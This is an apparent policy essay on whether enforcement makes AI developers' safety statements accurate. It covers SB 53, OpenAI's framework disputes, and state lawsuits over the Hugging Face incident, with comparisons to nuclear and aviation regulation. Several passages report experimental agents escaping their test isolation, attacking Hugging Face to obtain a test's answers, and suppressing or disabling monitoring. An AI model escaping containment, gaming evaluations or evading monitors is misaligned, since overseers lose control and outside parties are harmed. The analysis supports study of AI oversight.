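SB 53's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith could protect OpenAI's assurance that it followed the framework. The company published its interpretation of the framework alongside the model, which a company hiding a breach would not normally do. But it had chosen the framework's wording itself and clarified it only when it released the model. A judge could still reasonably accept that OpenAI believed its assurance and had some grounds for it.

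But the exception would not excuse a failure to follow the framework, so a court would still have to decide what the framework required. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. A framework is not a contract, but the same approach would make sense because OpenAI wrote the framework alone and could have clarified it before the release. Otherwise, a developer could wait for a model's test results and then choose whichever reading let it release the model.

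OpenAI might argue instead that the system card amended the framework. That argument seems weak, because SB 53 requires a developer to publish the modified framework itself, with a justification.

California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. No penalty has become public.

### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. In it, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for the four risks in the EU's code of practice, including cyberattacks and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would assign the model a tier from one to three, and the tier would determine the safeguards.

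Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that OpenAI published no tiers for its next three major releases: a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. In September, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026.

OpenAI answered it was "confident" it had complied. It said the Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its safety work, and that the newer document explained how this work met particular legal requirements. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under the older framework and rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity.

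This reply suggests that OpenAI did serious safety work, but not that it did the work it had promised. A reactor operator that replaces the tests in its safety documents with others has departed from those documents, even if the new tests are just as good. The Midas Project also says that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment of loss of control, so for that risk OpenAI may have had no substitute.

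The system cards do not show whether OpenAI never assigned the tiers or assigned them privately. OpenAI departed from its framework if it never assigned them, but may have followed it if it only kept them private. Even then, it would have to show that its system cards adequately summarised its assessments of catastrophic risk, as SB 53 requires. The attorney general could find out which happened by asking for the assessments.

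The September accusation looks stronger than the February one because it depends less on interpretation. OpenAI either assigned a tier for loss of control or did not. The possible penalty is still modest, at most $3 million if a court counted one violation for each release, or $12 million if it counted each of the 12 missing tiers.

Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks SB 53 demands very little. He told Nolan that it lets companies "adopt a voluntary safety plan" of their choice, as long as they follow it and are honest about it.

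### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment that was supposed to isolate them from the internet. AI agents running on those models got out and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. California says that about 700 agents took part and that the attack lasted roughly two and a half days (Headwaters Wire, *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*, 2026).

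OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the company acknowledged in a report on 26 August that its models had bypassed the isolation controls and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The company said it was isolating its tests more strictly, tightening internet access and adding monitoring.

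Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been trying to obtain the answers to a cybersecurity test, and found that they had accessed five customer datasets. OpenAI said that the incident had not affected customer data. Both companies could be right if OpenAI meant its own customers, but someone who read only OpenAI's statement might wrongly conclude that no customer data had been accessed.

### California's lawsuit

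California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI Group PBC, which runs the business, and the OpenAI Foundation on 16 November 2026. He alleges that the company misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". The main assurances that he attributes to OpenAI, and the facts he sets against them, are these:

| OpenAI's alleged assurance | California's contrary allegation |
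|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. | In the weeks before the attack, it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. |
| It tested them in environments secure enough to prevent real-world damage. | It knew the models were dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment that they could exploit. |
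| It monitored its models robustly. | It did not set up the continuous monitoring that its Preparedness Framework called for. |
| It used appropriate safeguards throughout development. | It deliberately left out or removed protections during training and experiments, although it used them in public models. |

OpenAI has admitted that the agents escaped. Bonta says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. These facts are strong evidence that its monitoring failed in July, but a single failure does not show that an earlier description of the monitoring was misleading. California's case would be much stronger if the records showed that nobody was watching the tests OpenAI described as constantly supervised.

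Later disclosures may help California's case. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). A month later, it published research that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A court would have to check whether these weaknesses already existed when OpenAI made its assurances.

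Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua. Whether that disclosure was misleading depends on how OpenAI described the 27. If it presented them as a complete count when it knew of more than 80, it misled its readers. If it called them the most serious cases, or the ones it had confirmed so far, the statement may have been accurate. The two counts may also come from different dates or be based on different definitions of losing control.

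OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. He said that since the incident OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against its instructions or goals. The comparison with other laboratories may help OpenAI argue that it behaved as responsibly as they did. It does little to answer the deception claim, which concerns whether OpenAI described its own testing accurately.

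### The argument over the subpoena

Bonta's office announced its investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena on the 30th. Bonta alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply", Headwaters Wire reports. He says it sent publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with his office.

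No court is known to have ruled on this dispute. A company can legitimately object to a subpoena, for example because it is too broad or would expose security weaknesses, and Bonta sued less than seven weeks after serving this one. But if his account is accurate, it undermines OpenAI's claim to have been transparent. If the lawsuit survives OpenAI's early objections, he can seek the same records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial.

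Without routine inspections like those at nuclear plants, Bonta depends heavily on what OpenAI hands over.

### Why California may have left SB 53 aside

The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a nuisance statute. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary posted on the forum LessWrong, lists Bonta's claims in more detail and includes none under SB 53. Bonta also seeks the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of $2,500 per defendant per violation, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million, which also suggests that he is not relying on SB 53.

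This choice does not mean that Bonta thinks OpenAI complied with SB 53. The older law has several advantages for him:

- He does not have to connect OpenAI's statements to catastrophic risk. Access to five datasets is a long way from 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, so OpenAI could have argued that SB 53 did not cover some of its statements.
- OpenAI cannot defend a misleading statement by showing that it was reasonable and made in good faith.
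- He can challenge statements that OpenAI made before SB 53 took effect in January 2026.
- He can ask the court to change how OpenAI works and make it repay money. SB 53's penalty section provides only for fines.

The disadvantage is that Bonta gives up his simplest argument, that OpenAI broke the law by not following its own published framework. Under the fraudulent branch of the Unfair Competition Law, the missing monitoring is mainly evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading. Bonta could also have alleged a violation of SB 53 under the unlawful branch, and he might still ask to add that claim. If he doesn't, the case may reveal little about how courts will interpret SB 53.

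In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

Bonta may also have been able to bring a contract claim. When he cleared OpenAI's restructuring in 2025, the company signed a binding agreement that included security commitments and an internal committee to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Vinyas's summary does not list a claim for breaching that agreement either.

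### What California has to prove

To prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading, California must show that they were likely to deceive the public, whatever the company believed. OpenAI's best defence is probably that it never promised perfect containment, and that readers could tell from its warnings about dangerous models that safeguards could fail. Bonta says OpenAI has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

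That defence would work better for a promise of "appropriate safeguards", which people can interpret differently, than for one of "constant oversight", which is easier to test. If the company's logs show that nobody supervised an experiment for a whole weekend, a general warning about the dangers of AI would not make the claim of constant oversight true. The exact wording and audience of each statement will also matter, and OpenAI may argue that a technical report for researchers is not advertising.

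Vinyas notes that Bonta also has a second, more unusual theory, which treats the agents' own deception of outside computer systems as fraudulent conduct by OpenAI. To win on this theory, he would have to persuade a court that a company's business practices include what its software did against instructions. OpenAI could answer that it did not choose or approve the deception, though Bonta could reply that the company chose to run the experiment. A ruling for California on this point could make a developer liable even if its public statements were all accurate.

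**Unfair conduct.** California must show that developing such capable models without matching safeguards was unfair, under whichever of the competing tests the court adopts. OpenAI can argue that researchers have to test dangerous abilities to learn how to control them. But such testing does not require a weakly isolated environment, so California will probably focus on the safeguards OpenAI could have added.

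To prove **public nuisance**, California must show a substantial and unreasonable interference with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people. It does not need to prove that anyone believed a false statement. Bonta argues that OpenAI's agents obstructed the free use of property and that the company's continuing practices threaten anyone with an internet-connected device.

OpenAI's strongest answer is that known attacks on particular organisations are not an injury to the whole public, and that a risk of future attacks is too speculative. Earlier nuisance cases support both sides. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld liability against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for home interiors while knowing its dangers. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court overturned a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, declining to extend nuisance law to the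 marketing of a lawful product.

Nuisance remedies are forward-looking, so OpenAI can also cite its new safeguards as evidence that the court does not need to intervene. In response, California may cite the company's pause in training its most capable models, which OpenAI announced on 25 September and ended six days later.

### How much could OpenAI have to pay?

California's penalties depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000. If it counted misleading statements by the number of people who received them, as courts sometimes do in advertising cases, 10,000 recipients would bring the maximum to $50 million. Both figures are illustrative and do not estimate what Bonta will win.

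Bonta also wants OpenAI to return money it obtained improperly and to surrender profits from the alleged violations. Those sums could be larger but would be hard to calculate because the attack occurred during research, so California would have to identify revenue that came from the misleading statements or unsafe practices. A court order about testing might therefore affect OpenAI more than the payments would. Vinyas describes the requested order as somewhat underspecified, which could leave OpenAI unsure what it had to do.

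### Florida's lawsuit

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face incident. Attorney General James Uthmeier brought the case under his office's power to enforce state consumer law and bring common law claims in the public interest. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that the complaint has ten counts and names as defendants five OpenAI entities and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally. Florida seeks damages, changes in conduct, the surrender of profits and up to $10,000 per violation.

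The case mainly concerns ChatGPT's effects on its users. Uthmeier relies on five kinds of claim, which require different proof:

| Claim | What Florida must generally prove | OpenAI's likely best defence |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive or unfair practices | A practice likely to mislead reasonable consumers, or an unfair one; for penalties, that OpenAI knew or should have known this | The safety claims were too general to mislead, or were accurate |
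| Fraudulent misrepresentation | A false statement of material fact, made knowingly to induce someone to act, and harm to someone who relied on it | Nobody at OpenAI knew the statement was false |
| Negligence | A failure to take reasonable care that caused harm | A user's own decision or someone else's crime caused the harm |
| Strict liability | A defective product that caused harm | ChatGPT is not a product |
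| Public nuisance | Harm to the public that the company is responsible for | The injuries are to individuals, with different causes |

OpenAI has already used some of these defences in private lawsuits, in which the families' lawyers argue that ChatGPT contributed to a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss three of these suits, arguing that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable when somebody uses factual information to commit a crime. OpenAI has also raised a free-speech defence, which one victim's widow disputes, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

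These arguments apply to claims about what the chatbot told a user. They are less useful against a claim that OpenAI misdescribed the chatbot to its customers, because a company can advertise its product deceptively without being to blame for a crime. To hold Altman liable, Florida would also need to connect him to the conduct, for example by showing that he made or approved particular statements.

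The main known ruling in the Florida case came in September, when a federal judge returned it to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). That ruling does not establish whether OpenAI misled anyone.

Later that month Uthmeier asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The request was part of the original case, according to Rohrer (2026). *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing* also reports that Uthmeier had earlier expanded his investigation to consider criminal charges. No decision on the injunction is known. Judges usually consider whether the plaintiff is likely to win when deciding such requests, so a decision could give the first judicial view of Florida's evidence.

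### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts. The states share lawyers, and their complaints use many of the same passages. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) identifies the main allegation as that OpenAI made unfounded safety claims about harmful products, with emphasis on what it told parents. The states cite examples of ChatGPT encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting with violence or suicide.

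Some of the statements the states challenge are easier to attack than others. OpenAI allegedly called ChatGPT "trustworthy and reliable", which a court might dismiss as puffery unless the company supported it with something more specific. OpenAI also rated its app 12+ and 13+. A parent could reasonably take such a rating as a factual claim that the app is suitable for a child of that age, and the states can test that claim against how the app behaves. The states also cite an unfulfilled pledge by OpenAI to devote more of its computing power to safety research. This may be the easiest statement to check against company records, but the states would have to show that it mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT.

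OpenAI's best defence is that it provided the protections it promised and did not promise a perfect product. In a statement quoted in Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), it said that it had "built industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system could be perfect. The states will reply that some of the protections are easy to get around. If they can show that OpenAI knew this and still assured parents that the protections worked, its general admission of imperfection would not help it much.

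The states also cite the Hugging Face incident. According to Vinyas, most of them argue mainly that by hiding such incidents, OpenAI kept evidence about ChatGPT's safety from its users. California focuses instead on the owners of the systems that the agents attacked and on the wider public. Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, and Arkansas and Florida also refer to the incidents in their nuisance claims.

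Most of the states therefore have to connect a failure in a research experiment to a consumer's decision about a chatbot. OpenAI can answer that its customers were not using the experimental models. That answer is reasonable when the customer wanted help with a recipe, but weaker when the customer was a business that let OpenAI's agents work on its computers and relied on OpenAI's account of how well it could control the agents.

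Counting Florida, courts in nine states will consider many of the same claims. A decision in one will not bind the others, so OpenAI could win in Idaho and lose in Iowa on similar evidence. Platformer notes that the states are using a consumer protection strategy that won $942 million from Meta. If OpenAI settles without admitting wrongdoing, these cases may leave the law on safety claims as unclear as the Boeing and Vale settlements did.

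### Can a developer be liable after warning everyone?

Four advocacy organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's Unfair Competition Law on 12 November 2026. Their filing, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), relies heavily on the companies' own warnings about AI. It quotes executives on the danger of human extinction and cites Anthropic's statement that the insurance industry might be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident. The organisations agree with these warnings and argue that the companies "must be stopped".

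The organisations' opening argument is almost the reverse of an overstatement claim. They describe the defendants as "frank" about the dangers and treat that frankness as evidence that the companies acted knowingly. A warning can prevent customers from being misled, but it does not necessarily make dangerous conduct fair. The companies can reply that using candid risk statements against them would encourage every developer to say less about risk.

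Unlike Bonta, the organisations must also have lost money or property to sue, because they are private plaintiffs. California's Supreme Court made this requirement easier to meet in a 2023 case against the insurer Aetna, when it held that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to counter an unfair practice, as long as it did not spend that time on the lawsuit. An advocacy group might therefore qualify if it moved staff from other projects to help people respond to AI attacks, but it would have a harder time if it only continued its usual campaign against the companies.

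## Does enforcement make safety statements more accurate?

Enforcement probably makes companies look harder for errors in their safety documents, at least when inspectors are looking too. It is harder to show that the documents become more accurate, because regulators can count only the errors that somebody finds. Enforcement can also backfire if a company can withdraw a promise instead of keeping it.

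### Two predictions

The argument for penalties is that they make it worthwhile for companies to check that they are doing what they promised. Suppose a company promises monthly pump tests, and making sure crews carry them out costs $50,000 a year. If the penalty for missing tests is $1 million and the chance of discovery is 10% a year, the expected penalty is $100,000 a year, twice the cost of checking.

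But the company could also promise to test its pumps "regularly" instead of "monthly". This edit takes almost no effort and removes most of the legal risk, because the vaguer promise is harder to contradict. Readers also learn less from it.

The effect of enforcement therefore depends largely on whether the company can change the promise. An American reactor operator needs the NRC's approval to drop a test from its technical specifications, whereas SB 53 lets an AI developer drop one from its framework as long as it publishes the change and a justification. Enforcement seems more likely to lead to more checking in nuclear power and to vaguer promises in AI.

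### What reactor operators found after Millstone

In October 1996 the NRC adopted its policy on departures from final safety analysis reports (FSARs). The same month, the NRC's *Request for Information Pursuant to 10 CFR 50.54(f)* (1996) required reactor operators to explain how they kept their plants within their design bases.

NRC's *Causes and Significance of Design-Basis Issues at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (2000) has the best figures on what operators found. The figures cover "design-basis issues", mainly conditions that were outside a plant's design basis or that nobody had analysed. These issues overlap with FSAR departures, but moving a sewer line, for example, may depart from the FSAR without affecting the design basis.

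Operators reported 194 design-basis issues in 1995, 377 in 1996 and 563 in 1997. About 70% of the 1997 reports involved design errors dating from original licensing. In the oldest plants, such errors had gone unnoticed for more than 20 years.

The new enforcement policy cannot fully explain the increase, because most of 1996 had passed before it appeared. The NRC linked the increase to its inspections, surveys and notices, and to the reviews operators carried out in response. Plants that received more hours of engineering inspection generally reported more issues. Twenty plants reported none in 1997, and 13 of those had received less than the median number of inspection hours. When NRC teams closely inspected the designs of four of the 20, they found some potential issues, so the absence of reports could mean only that nobody had looked for problems.

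Most of the errors were not very dangerous. The NRC screened 449 of the 1997 reports and rated 22% as potentially significant for risk. Only three of the year's 563 issues met its threshold for an accident precursor, which is an estimated chance of at least one in a million that the condition would lead to reactor core damage. But design errors were involved in most of the five precursors at American reactors that year.

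The NRC also carried out about 70 design, engineering and safety system inspections between January 1997 and August 1999. *Completion of Staff Followup Activities* (Travers, 2000) reported that the inspected systems could generally perform their functions. The inspections led to one Level II enforcement action, against the D.C. Cook plant, and nine at Level III. There may have been so few enforcement actions partly because the NRC offered leniency for problems that operators found themselves.

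Honest reporting could still hurt an operator. A thorough inspection often led a plant to report more issues, and its engineering rating then often fell at the next assessment. Some plants received extra oversight as a result. A manager could reasonably have concluded that it was better for the operator not to look for problems.

Later figures are not evidence that the documents improved, because the NRC changed what it counted. By 2000 it was clarifying the definition of a design basis and dropping the duty to report minor design deficiencies, and Travers expected fewer reports as a result.

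### Who discovers the gaps?

The 1997 reports also record how each issue came to light:

| How the issue came to light | Reports |
|---|---|
| The operator did not say | 206 |
| By chance, through an operating problem or routine work | 119 |
| The operator's review of its design basis | 113 |
| The operator's follow-up to an NRC notice | 70 |
| NRC inspectors | 41 |
| Follow-up to a problem the industry had identified | 14 |

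Inspectors found only 7% of the issues themselves, but they prompted other discoveries because operators searched harder when they expected a visit. Slightly more issues were found by chance than through the operators' own design reviews, which suggests those reviews were missing a lot.

These figures mostly cover honest errors. When managers already know about a gap, a company review is unlikely to reveal it, so disclosure depends more on employees and outsiders. An engineer exposed the fuel transfers at Millstone, and an outside tip exposed the earthquake data at Hamaoka. In AI, Anthropic found its own missing filters after eleven months, while OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that its agents had attacked the platform.

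### Has cooperation worked at the FAA?

The FAA began to favour cooperation over sanctions in 2015. Its largest safety office, Flight Standards, closed 4,998 enforcement actions in the 2012 fiscal year and 881 in 2019, according to *Aviation Safety* (2020), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office. Across the agency, most of the fall was in warning letters and similar measures, while legal actions such as fines fell only slightly.

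GAO found that the FAA had not evaluated whether the new approach improved safety. Only three of eight offices had begun to study its effects. The evidence for the older approach was no better, since GAO (2004) had found that the FAA could not measure how well its enforcement worked.

FAA field staff told GAO that companies had become more willing to work on the causes of violations. They gave examples of companies that no longer felt a need to hide things, AIN (2020) reported. Supporters of leniency would predict this, but the accounts came from people who were running the programme.

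**Southwest Airlines** shows how the approach can fail. In January 2018 the FAA learned that the airline was giving its pilots inaccurate figures for aircraft weight and balance, which affect handling. Southwest disclosed the problem the following month under the voluntary programme, which requires a company to stop the violation immediately. By then the FAA was already investigating, because the airline's pilots had filed more safety reports.

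The errors continued. The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General counted more than 4,000 discrepancies of at least 300 pounds between March 2018 and July 2019, the largest nearly 7,000 pounds (*FAA Has Not Effectively Overseen Southwest Airlines’ Systems for Managing Safety Risks*, 2020). FAA inspectors kept accepting disclosures of the same problem, partly because Southwest had assessed the risk as low and partly to save paperwork. They did not make sure the airline had found the cause, and the FAA closed its investigation without enforcement action. The number of errors was falling, but the airline was still breaking the rule nearly two years after the FAA learned of the problem.

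The auditors also examined 88 used aircraft that Southwest had bought, mostly from foreign airlines. Checking such an aircraft against American standards normally takes three or four weeks. People authorised to act for the FAA approved 71 of the 88 on the same day as the repair station's inspection, relying on summaries from the airline. Southwest later found records of 360 major repairs it had not known about. By October 2019 it had fully inspected 39 of the aircraft, and 24 had repairs that were undocumented, nonconforming or impossible to verify.

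The audit followed a hotline complaint and an engine failure that killed a passenger. Whistleblowers alleged that staff in the FAA office overseeing Southwest had been raising safety concerns since 2018, according to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles federal employees' disclosures. The FAA could not substantiate some broader allegations, for which it had no specific incidents to investigate. The FAA accepted all 11 audit recommendations. Southwest told Fox News that it "adamantly" disagreed with what it called unsubstantiated references to its safety culture.

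More recent audits describe similar problems. In July 2025 DOT OIG found that the FAA had failed for more than four years to resolve problems with how SkyWest remotely returned aircraft to service after maintenance. Inspectors did not always notice repeat violations. Behm (2026) told Congress in *Oversight of Department of Transportation Programs and Activities* that a third of the inspector positions in the FAA's United Airlines office were vacant. The agency sometimes used video for inspections that would normally need to be done in person.

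Auditors tend to choose airlines where they suspect trouble, so these cases do not show how cooperation usually turns out. At Southwest, though, the FAA had sensible rules for leniency but did not apply them, so the airline could disclose the same violation month after month and had little reason to fix it quickly.

### Can a safety case reveal danger?

Enforcing accuracy, even strictly, will not help much if the work behind a document could never have uncovered a problem. Critics of safety cases make roughly this argument.

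Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, opposes a safety case system for the United States. Her main objection is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. People whose job is to argue that a system is safe will collect reasons to think so. In the email thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, Leveson (2014) added that reviewers have the same bias. She prefers specific rules based on past experience. She also doubts that the government would pay for enough experts to judge each company's argument. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

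In *Probative Blindness and False Assurance about Safety*, Rae and Alexander (2017) call an activity "probatively blind" if it gives people confidence out of proportion to what they learn from it about real problems. For example, suppose an AI developer tests whether a model can help with a cyberattack, but gives it no tools and only one attempt. The model fails and managers feel reassured, even though a dangerous model would also have failed. Every sentence in the resulting report may be true, so a regulator that checks only for false statements could find nothing wrong.

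The Deepwater Horizon oil disaster prompted calls for the United States to copy the North Sea's safety case system. In 2011, Rena Steinzor, an American law professor, questioned whether safety cases would work there. According to *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018), she was concerned that the value of a safety case depends on the regulatory culture around it. A regulator with too few experts, or too close a relationship with the industry, may accept a weak argument because it is long and well presented.

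Defenders reply that other systems have the same weaknesses. In the same email discussion, *NYTimes* (2014), Peter Ladkin asked why, if confirmation bias is so serious, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the FAA do not suffer from it badly. Leveson answered that a required process leaves no room for the bias, because the company does not choose which evidence to present. Southwest's used aircraft weaken that answer, because the approval process was prescribed in detail and the people responsible for it still relied on the airline's summaries.

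In *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?* (2020), Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, three safety case researchers at the University of York, reject the claim that companies write safety cases only at the end of development, but they accept that confirmation bias is a credible concern. They call the evidence for the value of safety cases poor, since much of it consists of interviews and accounts of successful projects, but say hardly anyone has measured whether other safety activities work either. They think researchers should ask when a safety case works better than the alternatives.

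Whether regulators should rely on detailed rules or safety cases probably depends on how much is already known about the technology. Detailed rules suit a technology with a long accident record. Regulators of a new technology have fewer past failures to write rules from, so they need the developer to explain its reasoning, even though the explanation may be one-sided.

### AI frameworks before and after SB 53

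Anthropic and OpenAI both changed their promises around the time SB 53 took effect in January 2026.

| Promise | Before SB 53 | After SB 53 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stopping | From 2023, it committed to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities | The February 2026 rewrite made delay depend partly on Anthropic's position relative to competitors | Narrower |
| Anthropic: reporting | It assessed models against set capability thresholds | It also publishes company-wide risk reports, and a roadmap of goals that it may change | More precise about reporting, looser about goals |
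| OpenAI: risk levels | The April 2025 framework tracked biological and chemical, cyber and self-improvement risks | A second framework, in May 2026, added tiers for four risks, including loss of control | Broader and more precise |
| OpenAI: cyber safeguards | The wording could cover any model rated "High" | In February 2026 it said that it had meant only models that could also work independently for long periods | Narrower, on OpenAI's disputed reading |

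Both companies' promises became more specific about what they would assess or publish, but Anthropic weakened the promise that could have burdened it most.

SB 53 may have contributed to that, because a promise to stop work is riskier once the law requires a company to keep it. Competition is a more convincing explanation. The law's maximum penalty of $1 million is trivial compared with the cost of pausing a leading model, and Anthropic cited its competitors and the lack of progress on federal regulation. In April 2025, five months before Newsom signed the law, OpenAI had already reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections.

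European law is a more likely source of OpenAI's new tiers, since the four risks come from the EU's code of practice. Developers also had technical reasons to rewrite their frameworks, because many of their tests had become so easy that they could no longer distinguish a safe model from a dangerous one.

Companies now divide their promises between documents, and this is the effect easiest to connect to SB 53. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for the California law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. OpenAI divides its two frameworks in much the same way. A company can put the minimum into the document it must obey and its ambitions into the voluntary one. The ban on misleading statements covers both, but the duty to comply may cover only the compliance framework.

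Two companies are too few to distinguish between these explanations. Any effect so far comes from the threat of enforcement, not from penalties. A better test would compare these companies over several years with developers that the law does not cover.

### Minimum standards, outside checks and leniency

Minimum standards set by law address vague promises most directly, because a company cannot delete a duty that the legislature wrote. But it is hard to choose standards that last. If a law had named a particular test in 2024, every new model might have passed it easily by 2026. Legislators would do better to require kinds of work, such as testing by outsiders with full access to the model, and let a regulator update the details. Even then, a company could meet the standard with a test that reveals nothing, so someone has to judge the quality of the work.

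The evidence is strongest for independent checks. Reactor operators reported more problems where the NRC inspected more, and the inspections seem to have prompted operators to look for problems themselves. But good checks need a lot of staff. The NRC's design inspections from 1997 to 1999 took the equivalent of about 32 full-time staff, not counting preparation, report writing or enforcement. The EU's whole AI evaluation unit had only slightly more people when its powers took effect.

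Whoever checks a safety statement also needs the original records and the freedom to choose what to examine. The people who approved Southwest's aircraft had the authority to look more closely but relied on the airline's summaries. An auditor who reads only a developer's account of its own tests could make the same mistake. One way to counter confirmation bias is to pay a reviewer to argue that the system is dangerous and see how well the developer can answer.

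Leniency for prompt disclosure reduces the penalty a company risks by looking for its own mistakes. SB 53 does not promise a reduced penalty for a developer that reports a departure from its framework, although the attorney general could announce one, as the NRC did in 1996. Southwest's case suggests some conditions for leniency. The violation must have stopped, a second disclosure of the same problem should not earn the same protection, and someone outside the company must confirm the repair.

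Leniency also depends on the other two remedies. A developer has little to gain from confessing if nobody is likely to discover the problem, or if its framework promised so little that there was no violation. A large developer may also care more about the bad publicity from confessing than about a discount on such a small fine. Anthropic disclosed its missing filters without any promise of leniency.
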